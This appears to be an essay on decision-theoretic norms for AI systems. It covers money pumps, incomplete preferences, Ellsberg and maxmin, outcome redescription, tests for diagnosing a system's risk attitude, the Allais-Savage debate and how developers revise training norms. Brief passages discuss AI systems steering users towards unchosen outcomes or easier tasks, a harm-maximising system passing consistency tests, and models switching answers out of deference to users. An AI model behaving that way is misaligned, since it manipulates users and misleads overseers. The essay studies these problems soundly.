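The most common objection is that a chooser that departs from expected value can make plans it later won't want to follow. Suppose a chooser squares probabilities and values every dollar equally. A fair coin pays it $100 on heads. On tails, it chooses between $40 and a second flip that pays $100 on heads. If it plans to take the $40, it is sure of at least $40 and has a 50% chance of $60 more, which is worth 40 + 0.25 × 60 = $55 to it. If it plans to flip again, it has a 75% chance of $100, which is worth 0.5625 × 100 = $56.25. So it plans to flip again. But if the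 first coin lands on tails, the second flip is worth only $25 to it, and it would rather have the $40.

A trader can exploit this. Suppose the chooser starts with a contract that pays $100 on heads and $40 on tails. The chooser pays $1 to replace the $40 with a second flip. If the first flip lands on tails, the chooser pays another $1 to change back. It ends up with $99 on heads and $38 on tails, less in both cases than if it had kept the original contract.

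A more careful chooser would foresee that it was going to change its mind, and would refuse the first trade. But it would still pay up to $1.25 to make a binding choice before seeing the first coin, and so to avoid free information. Or it could stick to its plan and flip on tails, even though it would then prefer not to. An expected utility maximiser avoids all of these problems, because the outcome on heads doesn't affect what it prefers on tails.

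This is a serious problem for an AI agent that carries out long tasks, because a user who approves its plan needs to know that the agent will follow it. Still, Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk-aversion*, consider expected utility too restrictive, though they also find fault with rival theories such as Buchak's.

### Options that a system can't rank

An agent can also depart from expected utility by having no preference between two options that it doesn't consider equally good. Suppose an AI system manages a river for both farmers and wildlife. It scores each plan separately for crops and habitat, and its instructions allow it to give crops any weight from 40% to 60%. It prefers one plan to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every permitted weight.

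Plan A scores 10 for crops and 4 for habitat, while plan B scores 4 for crops and 10 for habitat. With a 40% weight on crops, A is worth 6.4 and B is worth 7.6. With a 60% weight, the figures reverse, so the system has no preference. Adding one point to A's crop score gives plan A+. If A and B had been equal in value, A+ would be better than B. But with a 40% weight on crops, A+ is worth 6.8, still less than B, so the system still has no preference.

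If the system starts with A+, it may therefore swap it for B and then swap B for A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with A, which is worse than A+ under every permitted weight. Johan Gustafsson has used a money pump to argue that rational preferences must be complete, that is, they must rank every pair of options. Elliott Thornley replied that a chooser can protect itself by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness still works when the aim is to predict how AI systems will behave.

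Thornley's rule blocks the pump only if the system remembers what it turned down. If it forgets A+ when a conversation ends, it can accept A in the next one. Incomplete preferences also give less guidance. They permit both A and B, so the system needs another way to decide, such as asking the farmers and conservationists.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that incomplete preferences may be desirable in AI systems. If people haven't settled how to trade crops against habitat, a system with complete preferences could steer them towards an outcome they never chose. The researchers suggest building systems that rank outcomes within a task but have no preference between tasks. Such a system has no reason to persuade its user to set easier tasks, whereas one that collects rewards across many tasks does. They admit that it is unclear how to build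 such preferences into AI systems at scale.

They also criticise expected utility more generally as a standard for AI, arguing that rationality doesn't require it, that following it exactly is often computationally impossible, and that it doesn't determine which aims are acceptable. No system can follow the norm perfectly in complicated situations, but a system might still do better by coming closer to it. The lack of any limit on aims matters more to developers, because a system that maximises expected harm can satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern condition, so passing tests of consistency doesn't make it safe.

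### Unknown probabilities

Expected utility also requires a single probability for every outcome, even when the evidence doesn't support one. Daniel Ellsberg's example is an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. Their first choice suggests that red is more likely than black, and their second suggests the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both.

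A rule called maxmin expected utility does fit them. The chooser considers a set Q of probability functions that are compatible with the evidence, and values each option f at its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = min over p in Q of Σ p(s)u(f(s)),

where the sum covers the possible states s. If every dollar is worth the same, a bet on red is worth $33, and a bet on black is worth nothing because the urn may contain no black balls. A bet on black or yellow is worth $67, and a bet on red or yellow is worth $33.

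The rule can also explain taking the $40. If a system thinks the chance of heads could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, it values the flip at $35, so it takes the $40. If it narrows the range to 45–55%, it values the flip at $45 and chooses the flip instead.

This rule can be criticised as too pessimistic. A system that follows it would prefer a guaranteed one cent to the bet on black, even though the chance of black could be as high as two thirds. A common compromise is to average the lowest and highest expected utilities, with weights that reflect how cautious the chooser is.

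Maxmin can also lead a system to refuse a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet on the coin wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and another does the reverse. If the probability of heads could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, each bet has a worst-case expected loss of $1.25, so the system turns down both if it considers them separately. Together, they would have paid it $5 however the coin landed. The system can avoid this mistake if it knows that both bets are coming.

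### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can answer many of these challenges by describing the outcomes more precisely. Someone who loses the coin flip gets nothing after turning down $40, and may regret it. If the regret is as bad as losing k dollars, the flip is worth 50 − k/2, so taking the $40 maximises expected utility whenever k is more than 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Richard Pettigrew among the philosophers who defend the theory this way. With this method, a defender can accommodate every preference that Buchak's rule allows and still rank options by their average utility.

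Unfortunately, the same method can excuse almost any other behaviour. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. This looks like a cycle, but if "an apple at time 3" is a different outcome from "an apple at time 1", the agent may simply value the later apple more. We could use the same reasoning to excuse the system that paid five cents to get ticket E back. If we can always redescribe the outcomes, any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, so no choice can be an error by that standard.

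Philosophers have therefore proposed limits on when two outcomes count as different. John Broome would allow the distinction only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier would make it depend on whether the agent actually has such a preference. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, prefer Dreier's principle but think that neither principle goes far enough.

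One of their complaints is that redescriptions are often incomplete. In the coin-flip example, a person who takes the $40 may also feel regret if the coin lands on heads. If that regret is as bad as losing m dollars, taking the $40 is worth only 40 − m/2, and it maximises expected utility only if k exceeds m by more than 20. Counting only k therefore makes the choice look easier to justify than it is.

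They also object that many redescriptions save a principle only by making it impossible to violate. In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest offered a large, a medium and a small slice of cake takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large one is missing. This violates the principle that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. We can save the principle by counting what the guest leaves for others as part of each option. Taking the medium slice and leaving two slices is then a different option from taking it and leaving one. The two situations therefore have no options in common, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

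Baccelli and Mongin therefore ask whether a redescription still works once it becomes part of a full theory of choice. It partly works for Sen's guest, fails for the choices Allais used against expected utility, and comes closest to working for Ellsberg's urn. In the urn case, theorists separate uncertainty about the urn's contents from uncertainty about which ball comes out. This lets them derive the choices most people make, but only by giving up expected utility for the two uncertainties combined.

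A developer can similarly require a redescription of an AI system's choice to predict a new choice. Suppose someone claims that the system took the $40 to avoid regret. The developer can promise that the system will never see how the coin landed if it takes the sure sum. That removes m, so the $40 should become more attractive, and the system should accept somewhat smaller sums. If it doesn't, regret probably isn't the reason for its choice.

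### How to diagnose a departure

Suppose an AI system takes the $40, and its owner wants to know whether to correct it. The owner can change the offer in several ways and see when the system switches to the flip.

The first thing to check is whether dollars are the right measure, because each extra dollar may be worth less to the system than the last. The owner can check this by offering raffle tickets instead. Suppose there are 100 tickets and one prize, and the system can take 40 tickets or flip a coin for all 100. It is then choosing between a 40% and a 50% chance of the same prize, so the diminishing value of money no longer matters. A system that believes the coin is fair should flip, even if it squares probabilities when weighing its options.

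The owner can then supply the probabilities, for example by showing the system a long record of fair flips and having someone it trusts hold the $100. If the system switches, it was probably acting on its beliefs. The owner can learn more by withholding the record and letting the system pick the winning side. A system that puts the chance of heads at 35% will pick tails and flip, but one that thinks the chance could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, and assumes the worst, will still refuse.

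Varying the stakes helps to separate the diminishing value of money from other kinds of caution. A chooser with $20 and logarithmic utility takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a flip for $1 to a sure 40 cents. Matthew Rabin showed that expected utility can explain very little caution about small sums. If an expected-utility maximizer would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. The first refusal implies that a dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value to them with every $210 they gain. If they became $10,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth at most about a hundredth as much as before.

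The owner should ask the same question many times to see how much of the behaviour is random. The owner should also offer 100 flips as a single package, against a sure $4,000, to test whether the system is cautious about risk or doubts that the coin is fair. Most of the risk cancels out over 100 flips, so even a system that squares probabilities values the package at about $4,700 and accepts it, but a system that puts heads at 35% values it at $3,500 and still refuses.

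The table shows what four noiseless systems would choose. All of them take the $40 in the original problem.

| Change to the offer | Logarithmic utility, $20 in hand | Puts heads at 35% | Allows 35–65% and assumes the worst | Squares probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in raffle tickets | Flip | Sure option | Sure option | Flip |
| Show that the coin is fair | Sure option | Flip | Flip | Sure option |
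| Let the system pick the winning side | Sure option | Flip | Sure option | Sure option |
| Offer 40 cents or a flip for $1 | Flip | Sure option | Sure option | Sure option |
| Offer 100 flips as a package | Flip | Sure option | Sure option | Flip |

A system may also have more than one reason for declining the flip. The chooser with logarithmic utility, $100 in hand and a slight distrust of the coin would flip if the owner either paid in raffle tickets or showed that the coin was fair. No system in the table would flip in both cases.

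Rewording the offer can reveal errors. The owner can swap the order of the options, change their labels or write the amounts in cents. If the system takes whichever option comes first, none of the four explanations in the table accounts for its choice. But the new wording must not change the problem. A system that takes "$40 from your employer" and refuses "$40 from a stranger" may have a good reason to treat the two offers differently.

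Varying the stakes won't distinguish a system whose utility depends on the square root of the amount won from one that squares probabilities, because both would take the 40 cents as well as the $40. The plan with two coins will distinguish them. Every expected utility maximiser that believes the coins are fair and prefers the $40 after tails will also plan to take it, whereas a system that squares probabilities will plan to flip but then take the $40 after tails.

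The owner still has to decide whether the surviving rule is acceptable. If the system misreads the amounts or favours the first option, it is making an error under any of these norms. If it has the owner's utility function and accurate beliefs, nothing needs correcting. A system that squares probabilities may be working exactly as its developer intended, but it is following the wrong rule for an owner who would not themselves pay $1.25 to avoid seeing how a coin landed before making a choice.

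## Whether facts about choice can change a norm of choice

Once an owner knows which rule an AI system follows, someone still has to decide which rule it ought to follow. Economists and philosophers have sometimes changed their answer to that kind of question after seeing what people choose. Expected utility replaced expected money as the norm partly because sensible people refused a gamble that anyone maximizing expected money would buy at any price. But it isn't obvious why what people do should be evidence of what they ought to do.

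### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume noticed that writers on morality often describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. Statements about what happens don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to happen. The fact that most people take the sure $40 doesn't imply that anyone should, just as a survey of common arithmetic mistakes doesn't change the correct answers.

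The argument needs a further premise that links the two. For example:

1. People who understand this choice and have thought it through take the $40.
2. What such people choose is usually reasonable.
3. So taking the $40 is probably reasonable.

A norm that forbids taking the $40 then loses some support. Observation can establish the first line but not the second, which is about whose judgement deserves trust. Because of the word "usually", the argument provides evidence rather than proof.

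Other premises make facts about behaviour relevant in different ways. If people have no duty to do what they can't, limits on memory or computing power can rule out a norm that demands too much. If people have authority over their own money, an adviser should respect a client's considered caution even if the adviser finds it excessive. The adviser can then learn from the client's choices how to treat that client, but those choices don't give anyone else a reason to change their norm.

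### The St Petersburg game

In 1713, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game that causes trouble for expected money. In the version that made it famous, a player flips a fair coin until it lands on heads. The game pays 1 ducat if heads comes up on the first flip, 2 ducats if it takes two flips, 4 if it takes three, and so on, doubling each time. The chance that it takes n flips is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so each possible length adds half a ducat to the expected value:

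½ + ½ + ½ + … = ∞.

Someone who maximises expected money should therefore give everything they own for one turn. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli wrote in 1738 that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his turn for 20 ducats. He proposed that the value of a person's wealth grows with its logarithm, rather than concluding that reasonable men are wrong. On this theory, the game is worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, and about 6 to someone with 1,000.

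Bernoulli also gave a reason for his theory besides its fit with what people do. He imagined a very poor man who finds a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The poor man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, but a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. This explains why caution can be sensible, so Bernoulli's norm doesn't depend only on people's refusal to pay much for the St Petersburg game.

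Their refusal would be weak evidence on its own, because they may have noticed that nobody could pay the largest prizes. If the bank has 2²⁰ ducats (about a million) and pays out everything it has after a long enough run of tails, the game's expected value is only 11 ducats. Someone who sells a turn for 20 ducats may then have accurate beliefs and be maximising expected money. Before we count a choice against a norm, we have to rule out explanations in which the chooser was following it.

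Logarithmic utility has a similar problem if the prizes grow fast enough, as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. If the prize after n flips is e^(2ⁿ) ducats, its logarithm is 2ⁿ, so each possible number of flips adds 1 to the expected utility and the total is again infinite. We could respond by putting an upper limit on utility, or by deciding that nobody's intuitions about such enormous prizes are reliable. We can't infer which response is right from people's reluctance to stake everything on this game.

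### The Allais choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais designed a problem that challenges expected utility, much as the St Petersburg game challenged expected money. Leonard Savage, one of expected utility's main defenders, later restated the problem in dollars. The table gives the chance of each prize.

| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
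| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could be sure of a fortune. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is five times as large.

No utility function fits both choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $500,000 be m and the utility of $2,500,000 be h. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

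m > 0.10h + 0.89m, and therefore 0.11m > 0.10h.

But preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.10h > 0.11m, which is the exact opposite.

The conflict is with independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition about mixtures. Each pair of gambles shares an 89% chance of the same result, which is $500,000 in the first pair and nothing in the second. If we set that shared part aside, both pairs offer the same choice. Independence therefore requires a chooser who prefers Gamble 1 to prefer Gamble 3 as well. (Buchak's rule permits the Allais choices, for example if the chooser squares probabilities and values the larger prize twice as much as the smaller one.)

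In *The Allais paradox*, Mongin (2019) reviews five studies from 1968 to 1979 in which between 27% and 61% of people violated expected utility on problems like this one. These results are good evidence that expected utility doesn't describe how people choose. Allais and Savage disagreed about whether such results also show anything about how people should choose.

### Allais's appeal to rational people

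Mongin argues that Allais intended his paradox as an argument about norms, although textbooks usually present it as an experiment that refuted a description of behaviour. Mongin's main evidence is the record of a conference in Paris in May 1952, where almost nobody defended expected utility as a description. The economist Paul Samuelson said there that he had given up on the theory's empirical validity and was defending it as a norm. Allais therefore had no reason to refute a description that his opponents had already abandoned.

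According to Mongin's reconstruction, Allais asked whether a rational person has to maximise expected utility. Listing the axioms couldn't settle this, because one can also ask whether a rational person has to obey them. Allais thought rationality clearly requires three things: ranking options consistently, using objective probabilities where they exist, and never preferring a gamble that, for every payoff level, gives a lower chance of reaching it than the alternative does. A person can meet these conditions without maximising expected utility.

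An opponent could reply that this list is too short. Allais therefore suggested observing the choices of people whom everyone accepts as rational, which he called "the experimental definition of rationality". If a prudent person who understood probability still preferred Gambles 1 and 4 after reflection, Allais counted that as evidence against the axiom. By specifying whose choices count, he in effect supplied the premise that Hume's point requires.

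Mongin distinguishes two conclusions Allais might have drawn. The weaker is that a rational person may violate expected utility, and the stronger is that rationality sometimes requires violating it. To reach the stronger conclusion, Allais would need people who hold a general rule, such as not taking a small risk of getting nothing when they could have a guaranteed fortune, and that rule would have to allow only the Allais choices. Mongin understands Allais's "rational man" as someone who tries to make each choice fit general rules he is prepared to defend.

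Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, instead interprets the dispute as one without common ground, because Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that an observation could refute directly, while Savage treated axioms as generalisations. If Heukelom is right, Allais's argument is more vulnerable to Hume's objection, because showing that people violate an axiom doesn't settle whether they ought to follow it. But the conference record supports Mongin, since Allais said there that the only question was whether a rational man should follow expected utility.

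Allais's own method of finding rational people was poor. Later in 1952, he gave a questionnaire to people he had selected, mainly decision theorists and engineering students, and 46% of the replies he analysed violated expected utility on this problem. But an academic reputation doesn't show that someone is rational about risk. The method can also be circular, because a researcher who thinks that rational people obey independence will select different people from one who doesn't, and each will find what they expected.

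### How Savage changed his mind

During a lunch break at the conference, Allais put questions of this kind to Savage, who preferred Gambles 1 and 4 and so violated his own theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine how he then talked himself out of it. Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
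|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, Savage's choice within either pair makes no difference, so he needed to consider only tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, both pairs offer a choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would take the certain $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

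He was relying on what he called the sure-thing principle. Roughly, if you would prefer one option assuming an event happens, and be indifferent assuming it doesn't, you should prefer that option now. He wrote that he seemed to have "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original choices.

Dietrich and colleagues ask what the error was. Allais had stated every prize and probability, and nothing suggests that Savage misread them or lacked self-control. Savage's reasoning gave him a new preference for Gamble 3, but it could not remove his old preference for Gamble 4. He reported that when he compares contradictory preferences, he finds that he no longer holds one of them. Here he lost the preference for Gamble 4, which Dietrich and colleagues attribute to his approval of the ticket table as a way of looking at the problem. His approval is unsurprising, because he had built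 his theory on such tables.

Someone else could follow every step, notice the same contradiction and lose the preference for Gamble 3 instead. Or they could accept Savage's conclusion while looking at the table and return to Gamble 4 when they see the plain percentages again.

A different table could favour Gamble 4. Suppose Gamble 3 wins on tickets 1 to 11 and Gamble 4 wins on tickets 12 to 21. Each gamble has the same odds as before, but the tickets on which both pay nothing are now 22 to 100. Setting those tickets aside leaves a choice between an 11 in 21 chance of $500,000 and a 10 in 21 chance of $2,500,000, and many people would choose the larger prize. Savage needs a reason to trust the preference he forms with one table over the preference he might form with the other.

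Savage's example of a similar mistake has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car. Savage says the man's first inclination was the error but, as Dietrich and colleagues point out, doesn't explain why the second comparison is correct.

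Savage's revision therefore shows that someone can reason their way to obeying the axiom. It is much weaker evidence that people who don't revise their choices are making a mistake.

### Experiments on reflection

Several researchers have tested whether other people change their minds as Savage did. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people a version of Allais's problem, then showed them two written answers that supposedly came from other participants. One paraphrased independence, and the other defended the Allais choices by appealing to certainty. Participants said which answer they preferred and why, repeated the process with small variations, and then discussed their answers with MacCrimmon in an interview. They moved towards expected utility during the interviews. But an explanation from MacCrimmon may have helped persuade them, so we can't tell from this result how many would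 have changed their minds on their own.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a study without the interview. Their 29 participants chose, read an argument against their choices, and chose again. People who had made the Allais choices read an argument from a fictional "Dr S", based on Savage, and the others read one from "Dr A", based on Allais. According to Dietrich and colleagues, 59% made the Allais choices at first, most people on both sides kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive. Mongin gives the same proportion, 17 of 29, but as the result after participants read the arguments. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was very small. Economists have since repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. The share who violated the sure-thing principle was about 41% both before and after reading the arguments, although many individuals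 switched in each direction.

In another of Slovic and Tversky's experiments, different participants rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's reasons higher, but then mostly chose in line with expected utility. So whether people consider the reasons before or after choosing may affect which norm they seem to support.

MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar mismatch in 1979. They gave 19 people many versions of Allais-type problems and asked them to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. Ten people always chose in line with expected utility on problems structured like Allais's. On average, those ten rated a rule favouring certainty higher than the rules behind expected utility. Mongin regrets that MacCrimmon and Larsson published only averages, because individual results would have shown whose choices matched the rules they endorsed. He proposes counting someone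 as rational for this purpose if their final choices on new problems agree with rules they accepted after reflection.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran the most careful of these experiments. They explained six axioms with coloured circles and asked people whether they wanted each axiom used to make choices for them. For example, someone who picked lottery A over B and B over C could have A chosen over C automatically, by transitivity. Participants then chose between lotteries themselves. When their choices broke an axiom they had wanted, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change their choices, drop the axiom, do some of both or change nothing. The decisions affected how much participants earned.

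About 85% of people wanted the axioms. To check that they weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck included reversed rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Participants wanted these only about 10% of the time. Yet people who wanted an axiom broke it about as often as people who didn't. When people saw that their lottery choices broke an axiom they wanted, they changed the choices in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and kept both in just over a third.

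This supports Savage more than the earlier experiments do, but the 47% is an average over six axioms, some much less controversial than independence. 83% of participants wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, and three quarters of those broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% of those who had broken it changed their choices, as Savage did, and 16% dropped the principle. Changing choices was therefore more common than giving up the principle, but only a minority did it.

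The difference in method may explain some of the disagreement. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that teach an axiom in abstract terms, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, from those that confront people directly. A rule may seem obviously right when it is about coloured circles and less so when following it means giving up a chance of $2,500,000. It isn't clear which reaction we should trust. The abstract statement removes distractions, but it may also remove the feature that gives people a reason to object.

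### Whose judgement counts?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show people to be fundamentally irrational. On his view, a theory of how people ought to reason must be based on ordinary people's considered intuitions. A theory of their underlying ability to reason is based on the same intuitions, so the two must agree. A wrong answer can then come from a momentary lapse, ignorance of some mathematics or the experimenter's choice of the wrong norm. It doesn't show that people lack the underlying ability, just as a slip of the tongue doesn't show that a speaker doesn't know the grammar.

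Cohen defends people against the charge of irrationality by giving their intuitions authority over the norm. But intuitions can be bad even after reflection. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had pointed out in 1980 that some people might think carefully about the gambler's fallacy and still accept it, believing that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. Few of us would say that this makes it good reasoning. Cohen's position also provides no way to settle conflicts between considered intuitions, such as those over Gambles 3 and 4.

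The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed using differences between people to decide such cases. A norm gains support if people who reason better, or who understand the problem more fully, are more likely to follow it. Stanovich and West found that students with higher university entrance test scores were more likely to give the textbook answer to many reasoning problems. On some problems about base rates, however, the relationship disappeared or reversed, and they took this as a reason to ask whether researchers had applied the right norm.

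This is more selective than counting everyone's choices equally, and we rely on similar reasoning when we trust an expert whose other answers have proved correct. But the students with the highest scores may simply have learned more of the textbook, and success on problems with known answers doesn't guarantee good judgement about a disputed axiom. And in a shorter online experiment on independence by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. Higher scorers may have had better reasons for their original choices, or lower scorers may have been readier to accept a correction. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat their analysis of these scores as only suggestive.

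Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans criticised the whole approach in 2011. They argued that psychologists confuse a norm with a theory of people's ability, and so infer how people ought to think from evidence about how they do think. Stanovich and West's work was one of their main examples. They recommended that researchers study how people reason without grading the answers against a norm.

Their objection defeats any argument that moves directly from "able people choose this" to "this is right". It doesn't defeat an argument that includes an explicit premise linking the two, since Hume's point is only that such a premise is necessary. But Elqayam and Evans are right that more data about test scores can't justify the premise. Anyone who accepts it has to defend it as a view about whose judgement deserves trust. A developer, unlike a psychologist, can't avoid norms by only describing behaviour,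 because training a system already involves rewarding some choices over others.

In 2000, Francesco Guala described another way experiments can bear on norms, which he called normative falsification. Defenders of an axiom often claim that people will want to follow it once they understand it. Savage, for example, told the Paris conference that nobody would deliberately violate his principles. If people understand an axiom and still deliberately violate it, that claim is false and can no longer support the axiom. This argument doesn't have to derive an "ought" from an "is", because the defender has already linked the two. It doesn't affect a defence that relies on something else, such as the threat of money pumps.

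Even then, the axiom may not be at fault. Participants may have misunderstood the argument or doubted that the experimenters would pay. They may also have rejected a less obvious assumption, such as that a gamble over gambles is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. Mongin notes that the Allais choices conflict with independence only if we accept that assumption.

### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

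Bernoulli gave up a principle because it conflicted with his judgement about a case, whereas Savage kept his principle and changed his judgement. The method of reflective equilibrium allows both. Nelson Goodman described it in 1955 for rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, we revise whichever we are more willing to give up, and we continue until our principles and judgements agree.

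On this view, a choice matters to a norm when it expresses a judgement the chooser will stand by. A slip caused by a confusing layout or a habit of picking the first option doesn't count. The Allais choices count for more because many people can explain them and still make them after hearing the arguments against them.

Reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee agreement. Savage could make his views consistent by giving up his preference for Gamble 4, and Allais could do so by giving up independence. To choose between them, we have to look at what else each position commits us to. Someone who rejects independence has to either accept that they may not want to carry out their own plans or explain how they will avoid this. Someone who accepts independence has to say that an extra 1% risk of getting nothing matters equally whether or not they could have had a guaranteed fortune.

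Georg Brun, a philosopher who has written on reflective equilibrium in logic, emphasises that formal principles can't be applied directly to ordinary cases. To test a law of logic against an everyday argument, we must first translate the argument into symbols, and a bad translation can make a good law look wrong. We therefore need a theory of how to translate, called a theory of application, and that theory may also need revision.

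Expected utility needs one too, because someone has to decide what counts as an outcome, as with regret over the coin flip. The contradiction in the Allais choices assumes that getting nothing from Gamble 2 is the same outcome as getting nothing from Gamble 4. Someone who would bitterly regret having turned down a guaranteed $500,000 may disagree. If "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −r, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires only

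0.11m > 0.10h − 0.01r,

which is compatible with preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 if r is large enough. With m at 1 and h at 2, r has to be more than 9. The regret must therefore be more than nine times as bad as the $500,000 is good, a claim that a critic can challenge.

### Would an AI system's choices count?

None of these writers was discussing AI systems, so applying their arguments to language models is an extrapolation. It assumes that a model's considered choices are usually reasonable. There are reasons to doubt that assumption, at least when it is used to support a norm that appears in the model's training data.

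Language models learn from text that includes many human choices and from textbooks that explain expected value, the Allais paradox and Savage's reply. A model that follows expected utility may therefore be repeating what those textbooks teach. Suppose a careful judge endorses a correct axiom 80% of the time and an incorrect one 40% of the time. If we start with even odds, one endorsement raises the probability that the axiom is correct to 67%, and ten independent endorsements raise it to 99.9%. But ten models that learned to endorse the axiom from the same textbook provide no more evidence than the textbook did.

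GPT-5.6 Sol's close agreement with expected value in Mikaelson and colleagues' small gambles is therefore very weak evidence that expected value is the right norm. Claude Opus 5's caution may also come from training, so it is similarly weak evidence against that norm. The same doubt applies when a developer considers revising a written specification because a model keeps departing from it.

Stanovich and West's argument applies poorly to AI models for the same reason. More capable models may follow a norm more often because they have learned it better or calculate more accurately. That would show that ability makes the norm easier to follow, but not that ability leads a system to discover it.

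A test like Slovic and Tversky's would also be harder to interpret with a model. If a model makes the Allais choices, reads Savage's argument and then switches to Gamble 3, the argument may have persuaded it, or it may have inferred from the argument which answer the user wanted. People can defer to an experimenter too, but deference is an especially plausible explanation for a model's switch because developers train models to be helpful and often reward answers that people approve of.

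Researchers could test for deference by adapting Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules. They could give some copies of the model Savage's argument, others Allais's, and others an equally confident argument for a rule that nobody should accept. If 60% of runs switch after Savage's argument and 55% switch after the bad one, most of the change is probably deference. If the figures are 60% and 5%, the model is at least responding to something in the argument, although it might still be recognising Savage's side of a famous debate. Unfamiliar prizes and new wording would make recognition less likely.

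Researchers could also test whether the revision lasts. Savage still endorsed his new preference when he wrote his book two years later, whereas a model normally starts each new conversation with no memory of the last. Researchers could ask the model to state the rule it had adopted, then give that rule to a fresh copy along with new gambles and both sides' arguments. They could also vary which argument came first across thousands of runs. If the model's final position depended mainly on the order, it would be hard to call that position considered.

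Passing all these tests would make a model's judgement more stable, but that judgement would still depend on its training. A model could still help to change a norm by finding a good argument. If it produced a new counterexample to independence, people could examine the counterexample for themselves, and its force would not depend on what the model chose or why.

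## Choosing and revising the norms AI systems are trained on

Economists have argued about the Allais choices for more than seventy years without agreeing. Developers can't wait that long, because they choose a norm whenever they train a system, even if nobody writes it down. They can also revise the norm later, so when a system departs from it, the norm may need to change instead of the system.

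### Four responses to a departure

Suppose a company writes in its specification that a travel assistant should get users to their flights on time. In tests, the assistant keeps booking taxis that reach the airport three hours before departure.

If the assistant is overestimating how long the drive takes, the company should retrain it or give it better traffic data. If its estimates are accurate, it may be aiming for one missed flight in a thousand when the company had one in fifty in mind. The specification doesn't include an acceptable risk of missing a flight, so the company can clarify the norm by adding its figure. If the tests convince the company that it should have considered users' time as well as whether they catch the flight, it should change the norm. It may also accept the difference if users don't mind waiting and retraining might damage something else.

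Clarifying a norm and changing it are easy to confuse because both alter the text. A clarification states what the company already meant, so the company should be able to point to something it wrote before the tests that supports the clarification, such as an example with a two-hour wait. If it can't, it is changing the norm and owes its users a reason.

Finding the cause of the departure, as in the coin-flip tests, rules out some of these responses. But if the assistant is more cautious than the company intended, someone still has to decide whose level of caution to adopt.

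### Whose attitude to risk?

Rethink Priorities describes two models for AI agents. A proxy agent represents its user and copies that user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer fixes or tightly limits the tool's attitude to risk and publishes its record so that people can decide whether they want it.

The choice between them depends partly on why people care about risk. For example, a cautious saver might learn that her financial adviser bet her whole pension and won, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. A proxy agent would have refused the bet. If her caution was only a strategy for getting money, she lost nothing, but if she also minds people gambling with her pension, the adviser deprived her of something she values.

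The agent's role matters as well. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name speaks for that person, so it misrepresents them if it is much bolder or more timid than they are. When people use an agent as a tool, they usually expect only a good result.

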